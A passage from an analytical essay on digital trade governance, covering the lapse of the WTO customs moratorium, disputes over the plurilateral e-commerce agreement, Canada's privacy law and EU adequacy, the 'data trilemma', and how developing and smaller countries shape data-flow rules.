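The text is poor evidence for the opportunity under the condition set at the start, because two realms reached agreement by dropping the subject that divided them. Still, they did reach an agreement at the WTO after more than five years of negotiation, which many WTO talks have not managed.

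### Yaoundé and the customs moratorium

WTO ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026, partly to renew the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Members had first agreed to the moratorium in 1998 and had renewed it at successive ministerial conferences. Under it, a government could charge duty on a film imported on a disc but not on the same film imported as a download.

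Technology companies want the moratorium because it makes their costs predictable. The Jakarta Post (2026) reports that some developing countries believe it deprives them of revenue. The loss is limited, because governments give up only import charges and can still apply their ordinary sales tax to downloads.

In Yaoundé, the United States asked for a permanent moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions and then for a four-year extension, which Brazil and Turkey opposed. The conference ended without a deal and the moratorium lapsed. When members tried again in Geneva in May, Turkey dropped its objection but Brazil did not, according to Reuters' *19 members of the WTO, including US, agree among themselves not to* (2026). The United States and 18 other members then promised not to charge such duties on one another. By September the group had 25 co-sponsors, including the EU but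 not China, according to the list in *WTO* (Kanth, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an organization critical of these deals.

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce contains its own ban on these duties, which will bind the EU and China once it takes effect. The EU has therefore made the promise in both groups, but the United States and China have not made it to each other in either group. Still, the lapse gives little support to Aaronson and Leblond's argument. Brazil was the last country to hold out, and the dispute was over the length of an extension. It had no obvious connection to the realms' different rules on data.

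### Is it a WTO agreement?

The supporters of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce wanted to add it to Annex 4 of the treaty that founded the WTO, which contains the plurilateral agreements. This requires a consensus of all WTO members, including those the agreement would not bind. In February and again in December 2025, the supporters asked the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, to add the agreement, but they failed both times.

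India does most of the blocking of new plurilateral agreements. It argues that deals among some members undermine a system meant for all of them, and that some of the subjects lie outside the WTO's mandate, as Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) explains. An agreement on investment has 131 participants, but opponents have kept it out of the WTO's rules 12 times. The data realms thus have far less power inside the WTO than in the market, because a country that Aaronson and Leblond would call a rule taker can block new rules there, even though it can't write them by itself.

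In Yaoundé on 28 March, the supporters announced that they had attached interim arrangements to the Agreement to get around the block. It would enter into force among the members that accept it, once 45 had done so. The supporters will keep asking for it to be added to Annex 4. In a joint statement, DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks, put the group at 66 members with about 70% of world trade. The 66 include each of the EU's 27 countries. The group has since grown to 67, or 40% of the WTO's membership.

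The EU and China are both part of the WTO e-commerce agreement. Xinhua's *China welcomes WTO interim arrangements on e-commerce agreement* (2026) reports that China's commerce minister welcomed the arrangements and hoped the WTO would play a larger part in digital trade rules. The United States, which had pressed for the talks in 2017, stayed out.

Governments are free to make treaties with one another, so the dispute that followed was mostly about the use of WTO officials and staff. Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala agreed to be the Agreement's depositary, the official who keeps the text and records which governments have accepted it. The participants also want support from the WTO's staff, including in disputes. India and Pakistan put the matter on the General Council's agenda in July 2026, and the United States and Brazil joined them in questioning it, according to Trade β Blog's *US,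 Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

Pakistan objected that a group which had failed to win consensus was using the institution anyway, without consulting the other members. It had no objection to the Agreement's content. India asked what the basis was for the arrangements, including a proposed committee, and warned about the precedent. The United States said the Agreement was not a WTO agreement. Singapore and China defended the arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala said that acting as depositary was consistent with international law and WTO practice, and that the participants should settle the wider questions with the other members.

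The rule on Annex 4 sets out how members can add an agreement to it, but not whether the director-general may help a group whose request has failed, as the participants admit theirs has. On the wording alone, her role looks defensible. The objectors' argument is stronger on the rule's purpose, because a veto is worth less if the losing side can get many of the same services without consensus. The participants have also made the agreement's status less clear by calling the text a "WTO Agreement" in their joint statement. Japan's trade minister also described it as a milestone for the WTO's rule-making, according to the critical magazine Third World Resurgence.

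The Agreement also raises a legal difficulty about equal treatment. WTO members must generally give every other member the best terms they give any member. Suppose Singapore charged duty on a film downloaded from Brazil but, as the Agreement requires, not on one from Japan. Brazil could complain of discrimination if WTO law treats the download as a good or a service, which is unsettled. The Agreement preserves members' existing rights under WTO law, so Brazil would not lose its claim. Singapore could avoid the problem by charging no one. For most of the Agreement, such as the rules on electronic signatures, treating everyone alike would be the easy option. The Hinrich Foundation reports that the negotiators discussed which provisions might raise this problem but put nothing more specific in the text.

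The argument continued in October, when the United States told the General Council that the director-general had no authority to act as depositary and the EU disagreed, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports. That put the EU and China against the United States and India over a text with no rule on data flows. The same meeting ended without a decision on the customs moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

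India had by then proposed safeguards for plurilateral agreements, which might mean that it is preparing to accept some. On that question, Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) answers "Maybe yes. Maybe no." The participants are taking the Agreement through their domestic procedures, and Switzerland's public consultation runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, in *WTO*). On 30 November 2026 Okonjo-Iweala told members that none of the WTO's negotiating areas had returned to substantive talks, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). Ministers next meet in 2028, though the General Council could add the Agreement to Annex 4 sooner if every member, including India and the United States, allowed it.

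## Countries that take the rules: Canada and the developing world

If Aaronson and Leblond are right about rule takers, countries from Canada to Chad have to adapt to the realms' rules and can't make the realms adapt to theirs. Canada is a good test of whether rule takers have to adapt, because it has capable regulators and plenty of expertise. If it still has to adapt, the size of its market is probably the reason.

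### Canada's promises

Canada has promised free data flows in both the CPTPP and the USMCA. Leblond and Camilleri argue in *Toward a Balanced and Inclusive Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) that these promises, in principle, limit Canada's ability to require companies to store data at home or to get people's consent before sending their data abroad. Both agreements make an exception for legitimate public policy. Leblond and Camilleri worry that a dispute panel could read this exception so narrowly that Canada couldn't regulate in the public interest, or so broadly that the promises would mean little.

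Canada also depends on the EU. An adequacy decision from December 2001 lets European businesses send personal data, without further authorisation, to Canadian companies that fall under PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for business. The European Commission confirmed in January 2024 that the decision was still valid. In 2025 Canada sold the EU €8.6 billion of digitally delivered services, according to the Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026). Much of that trade might survive without the decision, but businesses would have to pay for other legal arrangements, which small companies can least afford.

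PIPEDA took effect in 2001, and Canadian governments have repeatedly failed to modernise it. The latest attempt, Bill C-36, reached Parliament on 15 June 2026 and would allow fines of up to $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue. The law professor Michael Geist estimates that it won't take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Parliament had not yet decided on the bill in mid-September, Rijo reports in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026).

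A stronger law should make adequacy safer, but changing the law also carries a risk because the adequacy decision names PIPEDA. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) repeals the part of PIPEDA that protects privacy, and the Commission would presumably have to assess the replacement.

Canada does not look like a country that simply takes European rules. It kept its 2001 law for years after the GDPR took effect and still kept its EU adequacy decision. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) links the bill's rule on foreign transfers to the government's growing interest in data sovereignty, which is a domestic motive.

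### A running app in Toronto

Suppose a company in Toronto has an app for runners, with customers in Canada, the United States and the EU. Its Lisbon office signs up the European runners and sends their data to Toronto. The company rents servers in Virginia, a realistic choice because much of Canada's data is stored on American servers, according to the Balsillie School's *Canadian Data Protection and Cybersecurity* (2026).

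The company follows PIPEDA for its Canadian runners. If Bill C-36 passes, the company will also have to assess the privacy risks before sending their data to Virginia and reduce those risks, for instance through its contract with the server company. The law firm Blakes says this would bring federal law closer to Quebec's, so the company may already know the procedure from handling its Montreal customers' data.

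The USMCA limits Washington's ability to stop the American runners' data from reaching Toronto. It places no obligations on the company, because trade agreements bind governments. The Justice Department's rule on sensitive data could still affect the company. If it bought the location records of 5,000 Americans from an American data broker to improve its maps, it would have to keep those records from a partner in Shanghai.

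The GDPR applies to the European runners' data, but adequacy makes it easy to transfer from Lisbon to Toronto. Some kinds of data may be harder to move. According to *Opinion 26/2025* (2025) from the EDPS, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, if the company began to store patients' records for clinics, an EU country could, under certain conditions, require it to keep them in the Union.

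So far the company can obey all the rules, either by applying the strictest one to all its customers or by separating their data by origin, though both options cost money. The conflict would arise over the servers in Virginia. When the Commission assesses a country's data protection, it also looks at the rules for sending European data on to other countries. If the Court of Justice struck down the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, as it did the two earlier arrangements, the Commission might ask Canada to stop companies from passing Europeans' data to American servers. Canada could lose its adequacy status if it refused, but if it agreed, the United States could complain under the USMCA that the restriction went too far.

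This hasn't happened. When the Commission confirmed Canada's adequacy in 2024, both the CPTPP and the USMCA had been in force for more than three years. Japan and New Zealand also belong to the CPTPP and have agreed to European data clauses. For now, the overlapping rules cost Canadian companies money but don't make compliance impossible, roughly as the 2018 companion paper predicted. However, the EU's court in Luxembourg could make it impossible to comply with both sets of rules by ruling in a case about American surveillance to which Canada isn't a party.

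### The data trilemma

Leblond and Aaronson proposed a solution in September 2019. Their argument, which they summarise in *A Plurilateral “Single Data Area” Is the Solution to Canada’s Data Trilemma* (2020), starts from the claim that Canada's population is too small to generate enough high-quality data for a data-driven economy, so the country needs data to flow freely across its borders. It also needs people, companies and government to trust the system enough to take part. They argue that a country can have only two of three things: free data flows, a high-trust data environment and its own national data protection regime.

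The running app can illustrate each pair:

- **Free flows and a national regime.** Canada writes its own privacy law and lets data leave without conditions. A runner in Halifax has good legal protection until the app sends her data to a country with weak laws, where Canadian regulators can do little for her. Trust suffers.
- **High trust and a national regime.** Canada allows exports only to countries that meet its standards. The runner is safer, but the company may have to give up its foreign servers or stay out of some markets, and Canada may have to defend the restriction before a trade panel.
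- **Free flows and high trust.** Canada and its partners adopt the same standards, so the runner has similar protection wherever her data goes. Canada can no longer change its law as it likes.

Leblond and Aaronson choose the last pair. They want Canada to form a "single data area" with the EU, Japan and the United States, where personal and non-personal data would move freely. An international data standards board would manage it, and common rules would protect people and organizations from harm when others collect, use, store or sell data.

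The three goals are incompatible only in their absolute forms. If free flows means data may go anywhere without conditions, and a national regime means Canada may write any law it likes, some data will end up in places its owners have reason to distrust. Most governments want something less absolute. The EU and Canada have had different privacy laws since 2001, and data has moved between them with little trouble. Bill C-36 is an attempt at a similar compromise, allowing data exports but making the exporter deal with the risks.

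Under a well-known trilemma in monetary economics, a country can't combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest rates. Investors enforce that limit: if the country cuts its rates, they move money out until the government gives up one of the three. Nobody enforces the data trilemma in this way. Canadians have kept using services that store their data in the United States, so either they trust those services or the data economy needs less trust than Leblond and Aaronson think.

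Still, they are right that the goals compete. A contract with a server company in Virginia doesn't bind an American intelligence agency, so Canada can't fully protect exported data through its own law. And Canada keeps its adequacy decision only while the Commission considers Canadian law close enough to Europe's, so it gives up some independence. The trilemma is best understood as a trade-off in which more of one goal usually means less of another.

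The premise about population is weaker, because a country of Canada's size may already have enough data for many services. A better reason for Canadian companies to want free data flows is that many of their potential customers live abroad.

### From a standards board to a trade agreement

The standards board would have given Canada a say in the rules it follows. But the plan required the EU and the United States to agree on common standards, and a year earlier Aaronson and Leblond had described them as two of the realms that disagreed. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, suggested a looser version in a policy brief, in which a new organization would develop data standards and help create a "single data zone" among places with similar values (CIGI, 2022).

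By August 2025 Leblond had a smaller plan. He and Mark Camilleri, the president of the Canada EU Trade and Investment Association, which Leblond advises, recommended basing the single area on a digital trade agreement between Canada and the EU. Other countries could join later, which would help untangle what they call the "digital noodle bowl" of overlapping agreements. Joint committees that meet every few months and publish an annual report would do some of the standards board's work. Leblond and Camilleri also say that Canada needs to align itself more closely with the EU.

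In the 2019 plan, every member would have accepted common standards. In the 2025 plan, Canada makes most of the concessions, and the EU has made clear that it will make few. The EDPS holds that data protection is a fundamental right that can't be negotiated in trade talks, and that talks on privacy must follow a separate track. A joint committee could therefore discuss European privacy rules but not rewrite them.

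ITIF, an American technology think tank, gave the opposite advice in its *Comments to Global Affairs Canada Regarding a Possible Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (2025). It wants Canada to export the CPTPP's principles to Europe, and warns that adopting certain EU policies would break Canada's existing trade commitments. This is too strong as a general claim about privacy, because Japan and New Zealand have combined EU privacy policies with their trade commitments. But it could be true of a specific Canadian ban on data transfers to the United States.

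Canada and the EU launched negotiations on 5 March 2026 and announced their conclusion on 30 October, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement*. Politics helped the talks. Relations with Washington had worsened, and at the Montreal summit where the two sides announced the conclusion, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada was moving towards becoming the EU's first "associate member", as Scott reports in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (2026). The two sides have yet to sign the agreement. Lawyers are checking the text, and the EU must translate it before sending it to the Council and the European Parliament.

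Geist (2026), in *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects the text to stay private for months and to resemble the EU's agreement with Singapore, which took effect in February 2026. That agreement, like the EU's other recent ones, bans data localization. It does not cover broadcasting, audiovisual services or most government-held information, so under similar terms Canada could probably still require its government's data to stay in the country. Canada consulted in 2022 on a model digital trade agreement but never published one, and Geist thinks the European approach may now become Canada's standard by default.

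If Geist is right about the text, the agreement won't create a single data area, because each side would keep its own privacy law and the Commission could still withdraw adequacy while the trade agreement remained in force. The Toronto company would gain some protection against other barriers, but its transfers from Lisbon would still depend on the adequacy decision. The EDPS asked why Canada needed new rules on data flows when it already had adequacy. One possible answer is that adequacy covers only personal data and only transfers from the EU.

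Canada has behaved much as one would expect from the 2018 article. It couldn't get a standards board, and it is negotiating from templates that others wrote. But it can choose among those templates, and in 2026 it moved closer to the EU even though its digital trade is concentrated in the American market.

### Developing countries

Poorer countries have fewer choices. In *Data and Digital Trade Law*, written for the think tank IISD, Maciel (2026) describes a data divide in which a handful of countries and companies get most of the gains.

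Maciel doubts that data localization is enough to help a poor country develop. If Kenya required running apps to store Kenyans' data in Nairobi, an American company could rent space in a local data centre, analyse the data with software written in California and collect the profits there. Kenya would gain some construction work and a few technical jobs. She argues that to keep more of the value, a government also needs policies, such as competition law, that change how the gains from digital markets are distributed.

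Open government data has a similar weakness. Many trade agreements encourage governments to publish their data in formats that computers can read. A start-up in Accra could use Ghana's traffic data, but so could a global mapping company that already has data from millions of phones to combine it with. Maciel warns that companies with the resources to combine public and private data may capture most of the benefit.

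She also identifies unequal bargaining power and the cost of carrying out promises as problems for developing countries. The clearest example of unequal bargaining power is the American tariff deals of 2025 and 2026, in which most of the partners promised to let business data flow. These partners are clearly taking rules, though the American market for clothes and other goods mattered as much as the scale of American data.

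The exceptions in trade law don't help much either. Maciel writes that governments invoking the WTO's general exceptions often show that a measure was necessary but fail to show that they applied it without arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A poor country with few trade lawyers might abandon a privacy rule just to avoid a dispute.

Until recently, however, few trade agreements required the least developed countries to let data flow across borders. Many of these countries had therefore not taken on other countries' data rules, although they could still come to depend on foreign companies and equipment.

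### Smaller countries that write rules

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020. Its rules on data flows broadly follow those of the CPTPP, to which all three belong. Its newer parts encourage cooperation, such as "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies can try new ways of sharing data under a regulator's supervision. China asked to join in October 2021 and Canada in May 2022. Their applications show that small countries can write an agreement that larger ones want to join, but applying doesn't oblige China to follow it. DEPA has so far had more visible influence on other small countries than on the three realms.

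India has instead stayed out of the WTO talks and blocked their result, but its veto doesn't make the United States, the EU or China handle data as India would like. India's large market also gives it leverage that Chad doesn't have.

The most ambitious attempt is in Africa, where the members of the African Continental Free Trade Area adopted a protocol on digital trade in February 2024. Maciel describes it as the largest digital trade agreement by number of participating countries. More than 30 of the least developed countries could ratify it. An annex requires each party to give data from another party an equivalent level of protection, and to find and remove barriers to transfers. It also suggests shared data centres and cloud systems for countries that can't afford their own.

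If Ghana and Kenya both ratify the protocol, a clinic in Accra could keep its backups in Nairobi and expect Kenya to protect them as well as it protects its own people's data. This arrangement resembles Leblond and Aaronson's single data area more than the Canada–EU agreement does, and it includes none of the three realms. It will be harder to carry out because many of the countries lack the necessary regulators and infrastructure, and the protocol commits them only to try to set up data protection authorities. American and Chinese companies in Africa would have to obey the resulting national laws, but the protocol doesn't bind the American or Chinese governments.

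RCEP comes closer to a case of a realm following rules that others made, since China belongs to it and the smaller countries of South-East Asia led the negotiations. Maciel treats it as a separate Asian model of privacy rules. But RCEP's exceptions are broad and its members can't take disputes over electronic commerce to a panel, so China gave up very little.

The CPTPP requires more, and none of the three realms is a member. China has applied, and ITIF says the EU has been discussing possible membership. To join, China would have to persuade members such as Canada, Chile and Peru that its controls on data exports go no further than necessary. This would be the first time smaller countries had held one of the realms to a strict rule on data flows, though the rule is largely American.
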